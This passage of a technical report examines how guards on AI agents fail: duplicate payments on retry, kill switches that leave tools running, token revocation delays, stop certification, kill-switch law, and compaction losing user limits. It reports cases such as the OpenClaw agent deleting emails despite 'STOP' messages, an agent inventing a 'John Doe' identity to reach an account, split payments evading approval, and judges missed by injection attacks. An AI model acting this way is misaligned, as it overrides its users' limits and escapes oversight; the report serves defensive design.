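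Li recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action and replace whatever key the model supplies on a retry. To do this, the harness must recognise when two differently worded calls are for the same purchase, which depends on their meaning and can't be settled in general by a fixed rule. An owner can avoid this problem by tying the key to the employee's request, so that one request for paper can lead to only one payment, but then the assistant can't split an order between two suppliers without a new request.

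### Resuming a paused run

Duplicates can also occur when nothing has failed. Suppose one step of a workflow pays a 150-euro deposit and then asks a person whether to order the rest. According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph restarts that step from the beginning after the person answers, so the step pays the deposit again.

Khan tested this on the same frameworks as the sibling leak. The effect happened twice in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. It happened once in LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK, which save completed work and restore it when the run resumes. LangGraph also avoids the repeat if the payment has its own step. In all 1,000 of Khan's random workflows, the step with the approval gate ran again, but effects in other, completed steps were not repeated.

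A crash can undo even that protection. LangGraph saves a finished step's results and the record of the run's progress separately, in no fixed order. When Khan stopped the program at the same point on different machines, one machine reran the finished step and repeated its effect, and another didn't. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate, and three proposed code changes would make LangGraph save the results first.

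Temporal prevents such repeats by writing the result of every completed action to a log. After a crash, the program runs again from the start, but when it reaches an action whose result is in the log, Temporal returns that result without carrying out the action:

```
first run:      pay deposit        service pays 150, result logged
                wait for a person  program crashes
second run:     pay deposit        logged result returned, nothing paid
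                wait for a person  answer arrives, run continues
```

Khan forced this by shutting down the program during an approval pause and starting a new copy that had only the log. The effect from before the pause happened only once. For an agent, the log must also include the model's replies. Otherwise the model might write a different plan in the second run, and the log would have no results for that plan's actions.

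If the program crashes after starting an action but before recording its result, Temporal's log doesn't show whether the action took effect. A payment may or may not have gone through, for example, and the uncertainty is the same as after a timeout in a harness. Khan also saw actions take effect after Temporal had reported them as timed out. Retrying such an action would repeat its effect unless the request carried an idempotency key. The log therefore prevents repeats only of actions recorded as finished, and the rest need idempotency keys.

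### How duplicates corrupt the spending record

A duplicate costs the office 150 euros, and it can also leave the recorded spending below the real spending. After a timeout, the harness has to decide what to do with the 150 euros it reserved, and the decision affects both figures:

| What the harness does | If the service pays the first request, even late | If the request was lost |
|---|---|---|
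| Cancels the reservation | 150 spent, 0 recorded | 0 spent, 0 recorded |
| Counts the payment as made | 150 spent, 150 recorded | 0 spent, 150 recorded |
| Pays again under the same reservation, no key | 300 spent, 150 recorded | 150 spent, 150 recorded |
| Pays again under a new reservation, no key | 300 spent, 300 recorded | 150 spent, 300 recorded |
| Pays again under the same reservation, same key | 150 spent, 150 recorded | 150 spent, 150 recorded |

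Cancelling the reservation, or paying again without a new one, can leave the record of spending too low, and the gate will then allow purchases that exceed the cap. Making a new reservation for every attempt protects the cap, but the office may still pay twice and will have less left to spend that day. Only retrying with the same key gives the right payment and the right record in both columns.

Reserving again for every attempt works only if the harness detects every attempt. It misses requests that the network delivers twice and retries that a software library below the gate makes on its own. Three payments of 150 euros that each arrive twice cost 900 euros, while the counter shows 450 and the gate would still allow another 50. In general, if each recorded payment can take effect up to m times, real spending can reach m × 500 euros. The automatic retries in Li's experiment could send a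 request four times, which would raise the effective cap from 500 to 2,000 euros.

The owner can find such errors by comparing the counter with the bank's records, which show what the office paid. The agent's log is less useful, since a payment that the network doubled appears there only once. If the bank's records show more spending than the counter, the harness should raise the counter. It shouldn't lower the counter just because a payment is missing from the bank's records, since that payment may still be in progress.

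## What a kill switch stops and what it leaves running

A late request does more harm if somebody has pressed the stop button in the meantime. The fifth of the six premises is that a stop reaches everything that has already started. Whether the premise holds depends on what the button does, because "stop" means several things in products and laws.

### Five meanings of "stop"

Suppose the office manager presses the button at 14:00, while the model is writing a reply. The payment tool has just sent a request for 150 euros, and a helper agent on another computer is comparing printers. A supplier's website holds a standing order for paper that the assistant set up last week.

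| What the button does | What ends | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ends text generation | The model's current reply | Tools that have started keep running, and so does the helper |
| Cancels running tools | Tools that respond to cancellation | Other tools run to the end, and requests already sent take effect |
| Refuses new calls | Actions that have not yet passed the gate | The payment goes through, and so does anything that bypasses the gate |
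| Revokes credentials | New requests, once the services stop accepting the credential | Services carry out requests they accepted earlier, including the standing order |
| Brings the work to a safe state | Unfinished work, which somebody completes or undoes | Effects that nobody can undo remain |

Only the last kind deals with the standing order, because somebody has to log in to the supplier's website and cancel it. The assistant can't do this once the office has revoked its credentials.

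A stop can look complete while work the agent started continues. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has put a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The controller gets a reply confirming the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker on another computer can still read it and turn the reservation into a purchase.

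### Tools that finish after the run has stopped

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan also tested cancellation by having a test program cancel a run while a tool was running. The framework failed if it reported the cancellation but the tool's effect still happened afterwards. The result depended on the programming language and on how the tool was written.

Python programs can run a tool in two ways. An asynchronous tool hands back control whenever it waits for something, such as a reply from the network, and Python can deliver a cancellation at those points. A blocking tool keeps control until it has finished, so frameworks usually run it on a separate thread, a second sequence of steps inside the same program. Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside. Cancelling the run ends only the wait for the thread, as in this example with made-up times:

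```
0.0 s   payment tool starts on its own thread
0.2 s   user cancels; framework reports "cancelled"
0.5 s   payment tool sends the payment
```

In JavaScript, even an asynchronous tool can keep running after cancellation. JavaScript represents unfinished work as an object called a promise, and a program can't interrupt the work behind it. The usual cancellation signal only notifies code written to listen for it. As a result, the same simple tool that stopped cleanly in the Python version of LangGraph still took effect after cancellation in the JavaScript version.

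Khan ran a similar test with deadlines. In the table, "late effect" means that the effect happened after the framework or the surrounding program had reported the stop:

| Framework | Cancelling a tool on a thread | Cancelling an asynchronous tool | Deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | Stopped |
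| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Stopped | Asynchronous tools stopped; it rejects deadlines for blocking tools |
| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Effect happened first, then the timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no deadline setting for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool finished, then reported a timeout. Someone who reads "timed out" will probably assume the payment didn't happen. OpenAI's kit handled blocking tools best, because a developer who tries to put a deadline on one gets an error while building the agent.

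The purchasing assistant's owner can't tell from the kill switch button whether it will stop a particular tool. Two payment tools may do the same thing and look the same in the harness, but a cancellation may stop only one of them. A developer who replaces an asynchronous library with a blocking one could make the kill switch less effective without changing its code.

Two of the 13 public bug reports that Khan collected concern cancellation. One describes part of a LangGraph workflow that kept running after a cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex step ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. The clean deadline result in the table may therefore not hold for every kind of tool.

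Temporal, which logs progress so that it can resume after a crash, delivers cancellations only to tools that send it regular signals called heartbeats. In Khan's test, a blocking tool without heartbeats had its effect after the cancellation had reached the caller. With heartbeats, the same tool received the cancellation and did nothing. A developer can therefore make a long-running tool stoppable by adding heartbeats, but the tool still has to check for cancellation before each effect.

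Khan ranks these failures below effects that escape during an approval pause, because a tool that finishes late usually has only one effect left to complete. That is reasonable for a tool that makes one payment, but less so for a coding agent. One tool call from the agent may start a script that emails 200 customers, and the script could send most of those emails after the stop.

Khan's gate, SoundGate, refuses every action from a stopped run, including a payment attempted by a leftover thread. It also discards any of the run's actions that were waiting for approval. If the developer turns on its permanent log, its list of stopped runs survives a crash. When Khan killed the program in the middle of a run and restarted it, SoundGate still refused the stopped run's actions.

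SoundGate cannot stop a payment it has already released. If the manager presses the kill switch a moment later, the payment service itself must run a check to catch that payment.

### How long a revoked permission lasts

Agents usually prove their permission to a service with a token, a piece of data attached to each request. Many services accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without checking with the issuer each time. This saves a request, but the service may keep accepting a token after the issuer has withdrawn the permission.

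Okta, a company whose software manages logins, documents a kill switch of this kind for AI agents. An administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to the agent, and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator explicitly revokes them.

The delay puts a limit on what can happen after the stop. If a token has L seconds left and the agent can make at most r requests a second with it, then

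requests after the stop ≤ r × L

An agent that makes 5 requests a second can make up to 5 × 900 = 4,500 more requests if its token has 15 minutes left, or 300 if the token has one minute left.

The formula starts when the administrator disables the agent, so the time it takes to notice a problem must be added. Okta's switch doesn't respond to suspicious behaviour automatically, and the company tells customers who need a quick response to set up alerts and keep a written procedure. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. At 5 actions a second, an agent could take 9,000 actions in those 30 minutes.

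The formula also gives only the number of requests, not the damage they do. If the assistant's spending cap still works, 4,500 payment requests can't take the day's total past 500 euros, but the cap doesn't stop 4,500 emails to suppliers. A single request can also have effects long after the token has expired, as the standing order for paper does.

Explicit revocation shortens the delay only at services that check tokens with the issuer or receive its list of revoked tokens. Zhu and Wang point out that revoking a token also may not cancel other tokens the agent obtained with it, or stop work that a service has already accepted. If the assistant gave its helper a separate token, revoking the assistant's token doesn't necessarily stop the helper.

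### Leases and numbered stops

A lease is a permission that expires after a short time unless its holder renews it. To stop the agent, the office refuses the next renewal. This works even if the agent's computer is disconnected and can't receive a stop command, because the permission expires without a renewal. With leases of 60 seconds and clocks that may differ by 2 seconds, the service will refuse every request after at most 62 seconds. An agent sending 5 requests a second could make up to 310 requests in that time.

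Shorter leases reduce this number, but they must be renewed more often, and agents stop working whenever the renewal service fails. Failed lease renewals helped prolong the AWS outage of October 2025.

A lease is also less reliable if only the agent checks it. The payment tool may check its lease with one second left, stall for ten seconds and then pay after the lease has expired. As with other stale checks, the remedy is to have the service check the lease when it acts.

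Fencing does this without relying on clocks. The office keeps a number that goes up by one at every stop, and each request carries the number that was current when its run began. The service remembers the lowest number it may accept and refuses anything older:

| Event | Office's number | Lowest number accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool sends "pay 150" with number 7 | 7 | 7 | Paid |
| The manager presses stop | 8 | 7 | |
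| A leftover tool sends "pay 80" with number 7 | 8 | 7 | Paid |
| The service receives the new number | 8 | 8 | |
| The leftover tool sends "pay 60" with number 7 | 8 | 8 | Refused |
| A new run sends "pay 40" with number 8 | 8 | 8 | Paid |

The 80-euro payment got through because the service was still using the old number. After raising the number, the office therefore can't rely on the stop until the service has confirmed that it refuses number 7.

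Zhu and Wang tested the two steps separately. A worker program scheduled an action, confirmed a request to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway. The simulated service accepted the action in both runs that used cancellation alone, and also when the researchers had raised the number but not told the service. Once the service had the new number, it refused the action both times. It also refused after a restart, and when the request came from a program that had loaded its records before the stop. There were very few runs, but the researchers fixed the order of events in each one, so the results show that telling the service the new number made the difference.

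The service has to compare the numbers at the last point where it can still refuse. If it checks a payment when the request joins a queue at 13:59 and pays an hour later without checking again, a stop issued at 14:00 won't prevent the payment.

Most suppliers' websites have no field for such a number. The office could instead run its own small program that holds the only payment credentials and checks the number before forwarding each payment. The program couldn't recall a payment it had already forwarded.

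### Certifying that nothing can still act

With several services involved, the manager may want to know when the stop is complete. Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, covers one authority at a time, such as the office's permission for the assistant to buy things, and issues a certificate when no registered service can accept anything more under it.

1. The office retires the authority's current number. In the same step, it fixes a list of every service, queue and agent that the authority could reach, and a list of every message sent under it that still has no recorded outcome.
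2. Each service starts refusing the old number. It then looks for unfinished work and signs a report of what it found, with a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before it began refusing.
3. A checking program matches the messages. Each one must have exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a service refused it, or it expired.
4. The program returns one of three verdicts, "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

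The third step catches work in transit between services, which no service reports. Suppose the assistant's harness sends an order to a queue and then reports that it has no work left. The queue reports the same just before the order arrives. Both reports are correct, but the order is still on its way. Combining the services' reports can't reveal this, but a list of sent messages can, because it includes the order with no outcome recorded.

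The protocol can also let a job continue if it has a second source of permission. If the helper is comparing printers for both the purchasing assistant and the accounts department, the job can continue after the assistant's authority is retired, but only if the helper formally switches to the accounts department's permission, for the same task and with no wider powers. If the job needed both permissions together, it has to end.

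"Indeterminate" means that the evidence is missing, and Zhu and Wang prove that no checker could always avoid this answer. Suppose one supplier's system has no way to list pending orders or refuse old ones. It might hold nothing from the assistant, or it might hold a delayed order that it will place next week. Everything the office can observe today is the same in both cases, so any checker gives the same answer in both, or the same mix of answers if it chooses randomly. If it ever answers "stopped", it can be wrong when the system holds a delayed order. If it never does, it fails to confirm a complete stop when the system holds nothing.

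Waiting doesn't help unless the supplier guarantees a maximum delay, as in Li's proof about lost and late payments. The protocol never treats a timeout as grounds for a "quiescent" verdict, so one unreachable service can delay the certificate indefinitely. The "indeterminate" verdict still helps the manager because it identifies the supplier to phone or the card to block.

A certificate covers only the services on its list. If the office forgot to list email as a way the assistant can place orders, the checker may certify a stop while an order sits in the outbox. The fifth premise therefore can't be established without part of the third, complete mediation.

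The experiments support the protocol's logic more than its practicality. Zhu and Wang ran 17 cases on simulated services, including the runs with the worker program, and got the expected result in all of them. Six ended in "quiescent", three in "not quiescent" and two in "indeterminate", while the rest tested other rules, such as how to handle a repeated certificate request. A separate checker also rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. None of the experiments used a real payment or email service. Existing standards also provide much less than Zhu and Wang's protocol needs. In the Model Context Protocol, for instance, cancelling a task only requests that it stop, and a reply doesn't prove that the underlying work has ended.

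### Stops that leave work half done

Even a kill switch that stops everything can do harm. Suppose the assistant is moving the office's paper supply to a cheaper company, and it cancels the old contract before signing the new one. If the manager presses the button between those two steps, the office has no paper supplier, even though every guard worked as designed. If the whole job takes two minutes and the gap between the steps lasts 20 seconds, a stop at a random moment during the job has a one in six chance of leaving the office without a supplier.

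Older machines have the same difficulty. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with escalators, process plants and railways. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, usually safely, but a sudden stop can injure riders. Leaving the escalator running can also be dangerous. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, a man lay caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed, until a transit employee pressed the button. He died ten days later. A process plant must be shut down in a set sequence, and stopping a train in one place affects trains elsewhere. An agent that has handed work to several companies has some of both problems.

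For short jobs, the harness can finish the current pair of steps before it stops, unless one of them is the reason for the stop. It can also hold both steps back and release them together, as Atomix does with irreversible effects, so that a stop before the release discards both. Neither method suits a job that takes days, so somebody has to decide in advance how to end such a job safely. For the paper contract, that might mean reinstating the old supplier. A simple backup controller can often take over a physical machine, but an office agent rarely has an equivalent.

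Clean-up also needs permission, so a stop that revokes every credential and refuses every call will block the call that would reinstate the old contract. Zhu and Wang treat undoing earlier effects as a separate job with its own authorisation, and their certificate doesn't show whether anybody has done it. The owner could prepare a second credential that can only cancel orders and reinstate contracts, and give it to a person or a simple script, but the model that caused the trouble shouldn't have it.

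A stop that is too broad can hurt people unconnected to the problem. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. Narrower controls avoid some of this disruption. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account. But to stop a single session, the operator has to know which one is at fault, and a helper in another session may keep running.

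### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, comes closest to requiring the fifth kind of stop. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, it requires that a person be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". An assistant that orders toner would probably fall outside this category. That wording requires more than ending text generation, but it doesn't define a safe state. Perez notes that it also rarely settles who may press the button, when they may press it, and who is responsible if nobody does.

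Few other laws go even this far. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding duties to stop a system in seven. None gave a full account of how to coordinate a stop, what records to keep or when the system may start again. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible, the technical means were mostly missing in cases involving agents, while in cases of economic or informational harm mostly nobody had the legal power. The classification depends on the models' judgement, but it suggests that a legal duty alone would not have been enough in the cases involving agents.

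Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. Their main reason, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), is that no current rule requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

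All four powers act on the model and on access to it. If a provider cut off the purchasing assistant's model at 14:00, the office's harness would get no further replies, but it could still run a payment that the model had already proposed. The standing order would stay in place, and any tool already running on its own thread would finish. The bill therefore doesn't replace the office's own stop button.

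Because a stop can do harm, the bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider milder steps when writing the detailed rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then check this confirmation, for example by audit or inspection, and could fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. An audit could establish that a model had stopped answering, but to find out what customers' agents had already started, the auditors would need records from the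 customers and from the services those agents used.

The bill, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, had not become law by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress begins in January. In Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said he hoped the Democrats would advance it in the next Congress. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends.

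## When the model's actions change what the guard relies on

The last of the six premises is that the model cannot change the guard's rules, records or inputs. For example, a service that refuses old stop numbers protects the office only if the agent can't change the number. Anderson wanted a tamper-proof reference monitor because users might be hostile, but an agent can break this premise while doing exactly what somebody asked. Tidying folders, updating lists and cancelling orders all change data, some of which a guard may read later.

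### Four kinds of state

The purchasing assistant's guards read four kinds of information:

| Kind | Example | Can the agent change it in ordinary work? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The 500-euro cap | Only if the rules sit in a file it can write |
| Standing permissions | "Always allow payments to this supplier" | If the harness keeps them among the project's files or the agent's notes |
| Record of past actions | `spent_today` | Yes, because every payment has to change it |
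| Facts about the world | The supplier list, the status of an order | Yes, because changing them is its job |

The assistant doesn't need to write to the first two to buy toner, so a harness can block it from doing so. But agents have sometimes been able to edit their own permission settings. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the judge that reviews Claude Code's actions no longer takes its settings from files in the project folder, because a downloaded project or a build program could add more permissive rules there.

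Permissions can also expand in an agent's memory. Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a model condenses them from time to time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, the condensed version kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. For example, a supplier's remark that small orders need no approval could end up looking like office policy. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

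The record of past actions is harder to protect. Suppose the gate adds up the orders in a spreadsheet and skips any marked "cancelled". The office has spent 450 euros. The assistant emails a supplier to cancel a 240-euro order and marks it "cancelled" in the spreadsheet. The gate now counts 210 euros and allows another 290. If the supplier ships the first order anyway, the office has spent 740 euros, although the gate added correctly and the assistant did nothing outside its job.

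When a gate checks a fact about the world, the agent may be able to make that fact true. If a gate allows payments only to suppliers on an approved list, and the agent also maintains that list, it can make any payment acceptable by adding a name. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a customer of a simulated shop was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the look-up succeeded, giving it access to an account. A gate that checked only whether the agent had identified the customer would have let it continue.

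### Instructions that exist only in the conversation

People often give an agent limits in the chat, such as "no purchases until Monday". Only the model receives such a limit, and no program checks payments against it, so it isn't a guard, even if the model always obeys it.

What the guard relies on can also disappear. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, the harness has a model write a summary, discards the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this process compaction.

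In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete (her posts are quoted in Willison, 2026). She told it "don't action until I tell you to", which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the resulting summary lost the instruction. A screenshot shows her typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes while the agent keeps running commands to delete emails. These messages, like the original instruction, were text in a conversation. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

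Fortune (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* both describe the incident, but the public accounts seem to rest on Yue's own posts. The accounts differ on the damage. A researcher quoted in Fortune said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database records only that it tried to delete emails. The cause isn't fully settled either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand, but might have missed one.

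An experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*, makes her explanation plausible. They gave a similar instruction to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, still far too many for a guard.

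How often summaries lose such limits depends on the test. When Wang and colleagues planted one instruction in about 100,000 tokens of other text, the summaries kept 17 percent of the instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, in which 81 percent of 269 instructions survived the next summary. But the summaries lost 37 percent of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with only 6 percent of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task. If a summary drops a request for a feature, the agent can also find that feature in its half-finished files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing folder" may be written nowhere else.

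The losses accumulate because each summary builds on the previous one. In long programming runs with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two.

Spending limits are among the rules at risk. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, deliberately keeping the summaries short. No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after compaction the models broke the rules in 30 percent of runs. They broke a $100 limit on purchases in about 9 of 21 runs. Compaction had little effect on rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models broke a company's own arbitrary rules, which are the ones it has to write down, much more often.

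When Chen's harness put the rule back after every summary, using about 47 tokens, no model broke it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise reports a loss-of-control rate of zero when summaries kept the limits and 87 percent when they left them out. Putting the rule back is clearly worth doing, but whether the agent follows it still depends on the model.

Compaction can also weaken a real guard. In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as not uploading code before a review. Anthropic warns that the judge can lose such a limit when compaction removes the message containing it. For a lasting guarantee, it recommends an "ask" rule, which makes the harness prompt a person, or a "deny" rule, which neither the judge nor the conversation can override. The office's freeze on purchases should similarly be a setting that the gate reads before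 each payment.

### How a block changes the next proposal

When a guard blocks an action, it changes its own future inputs, because the model writes its next proposal after receiving the rejection message. If a person refuses the 240-euro toner order, the model may give up, look for cheaper toner, or propose two payments of 120 euros, neither of which needs approval. A log from a day without the refusal would not contain these responses.

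A rule that the gate can enforce exactly, such as the cap, holds whatever the model tries next. But feedback is a problem for guards that rely on a judge, because each new attempt after a block is another chance for the judge to miss a violation. Feedback also makes it hard to predict how much useful work a guarded agent will finish.

Ray proves that tests without the gate can't settle the matter, using two imaginary systems that each propose two actions. The judge gives every action the same score. In both systems the first action breaks the rule with probability q, and if the gate allows it, the second action is harmless. Logs recorded without a gate are therefore identical, and so are the judge's scores. The systems differ only after a block:

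| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Second action after a block | Harmless | Breaks the rule with probability p |
| Blocks needed to rule out every violation | First action | Both actions |
| Harmless actions blocked per run, on average | 1 − q | (1 − q) + (1 − p) |

The gate has to block the first action in both systems because the score doesn't distinguish violations from harmless actions. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, it blocks 0.8 harmless actions per run in system A and 1.3 in system B. An estimate based only on the logs and scores would be the same for both systems, so it would be wrong for at least one.

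Ray also ran a real agent, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo tasks with planted attacks. Each condition had 949 runs, and the two gates used judges of different sizes:

| | No gate | Judge with 3 billion parameters | Judge with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Calls blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25% | 18% | 24% |

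The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. If each attack needed a single call, a gate that blocked 78 percent of calls at random would have let about 10 of the 45 attacks through, so much of the protection may have come from the agent doing less. The larger judge interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

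In a separate comparison, Ray ran 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does. Some of them could be ordinary variation between runs of the same task. Repeating the runs without a gate would have shown how many to expect from that variation.

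### When blocking helps an agent finish

Ray's stricter gate made the agent safer but less useful. Two other studies, which tested customer-service agents for a simulated airline and shop, suggest that how much usefulness the agent loses depends on the kind of check and on what the agent has to do after the check blocks an action.

In *The Verifier Tax* (March 2026), the model that ran the agent also checked each proposal and returned the bad ones with a criticism. *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026) used short programs to compare proposed changes with the database, for instance to check whether a ticket's fare and timing allowed a cancellation.

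| Study | Check | Tasks | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Judge | Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| | Judge | Shop | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | Fixed programs | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| | Fixed programs | Shop | 62.5% | 57.8% |

Sah and colleagues' judge caught up to 94 percent of forbidden proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. They did no better without the judge, so it didn't cause the low rate. The design, which also added a planning step, used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. After about 85 percent of interventions, the agent looped or stalled. The harness carried out an action once the judge had rejected it three times, so the judge was not strictly a gate, but this happened in only 28 runs.

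The airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* had an easier job. The booking tools carried out any well-formed request without an error, even if the airline's policy forbade it, and the benchmark judged the final state of the database, so one forbidden cancellation could fail a task. When the agent was supposed to refuse the customer, blocking the cancellation could be enough to pass. In one such task, where the customer lies to get a cancellation, agents succeeded in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. Sah and colleagues' agents, by contrast, often had to do more after a block, such as get the customer's real details, and usually failed to do it.

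The shop results support this explanation. The shop's own tools rejected many forbidden requests, so the gates had little to add, and the drop from 40 to 37 successes in 64 runs could be chance. The airline gain appeared again in 750 further runs. *NOMOS* (2026), which also tested fixed gates, found a similar pattern. Violations fell 26-fold on airline tasks, where success rose, and 4.5-fold on shop tasks, where success fell slightly, which could also be chance. The two studies used different models and different versions of the benchmark, so they can be compared only roughly.

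Deterministic code can still encode the wrong rule. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and produced nearly all of the gain. A gate for baggage changes blocked 42 calls, but the agent should have made 40 of those changes.

### Actions allowed singly but forbidden together

The two 120-euro payments for toner each pass the approval rule because the rule checks one payment at a time. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives a more serious example. An agent may have permission to read internal documents and to send web requests, and can combine the two to send an internal document to an outsider.

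In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), a live agent combined permitted steps into a forbidden result in 22 of 60 runs. Nine models that reviewed a constructed case one action at a time approved almost everything, but they flagged the problem when they saw two complete runs together. They had missed it earlier because they hadn't seen enough of the history. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports the same problem with fixed rules. Without the rules that relate data's source to its destination, the guard still judged single calls correctly but missed forbidden combinations.

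The gate therefore needs a record of what the agent has already done. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gate that keeps a list of the kinds of action taken in a session and a table of pairs that must not occur together. Suppose leaking the budget requires both reading the budget file and emailing a supplier, and the table contains that pair. The gate blocks whichever action comes second, because the first is already on its list. If the table contains at least one necessary pair for every forbidden outcome, no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The program around the model keeps the list, so the model's output can't reset or forge it.

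The proof assumes that the gate admits one action at a time. Otherwise a read and an email that arrive together can both pass, like the two 300-euro payments. Someone also has to think of each dangerous pair in advance. With 20 kinds of action there are 190 pairs, and 1,140 triples for outcomes that need three steps. The list covers only one session, so an agent could read the budget on Monday, save a note of it, and email the note to a supplier in a new session on Tuesday.

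Forbidding a pair of actions also blocks legitimate work, as Schneider's ban on sending after reading does. For the split toner order, a less restrictive rule is possible. The gate can ask for a person's approval before any payment that would take the day's total to one supplier above 200 euros. The second payment then needs approval, but the first 120 euros have already been paid.

### Keeping the guard's state out of reach

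A developer can run the guard under a separate account or on another computer, and keep its rules and records in files that the agent's tools can't write to. The assistant can still call narrow operations such as `reserve`, but no operation lets it reset the total to zero. Joshi requires that standing permissions stay out of the model's reach. Joshi also requires the harness to reload the rules from their original source after a summary, so that an instruction garbled by the summary can't replace the real one.

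Protecting a gate's rules is little use if the gate allows actions when its inputs are missing. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* allow an action if they crash, to avoid blocking good work by mistake. If the purchasing assistant renamed a column in the supplier list and such a gate crashed looking for the old name, the payment would go through. A gate that protects money should block the action when it can't complete its check.

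The owner can't lock facts that the agent has to change, but can make the gate depend on confirmation from someone other than the agent. For example, a cancelled order should reduce the day's total only when the refund reaches the bank, and a new supplier should count as approved only when a person has added it. To catch invented identities, Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. In the "John Doe" case, the look-up returned an account whose identifier would pass that gate, so the gate would also have to check the name and postcode against what the customer had written.

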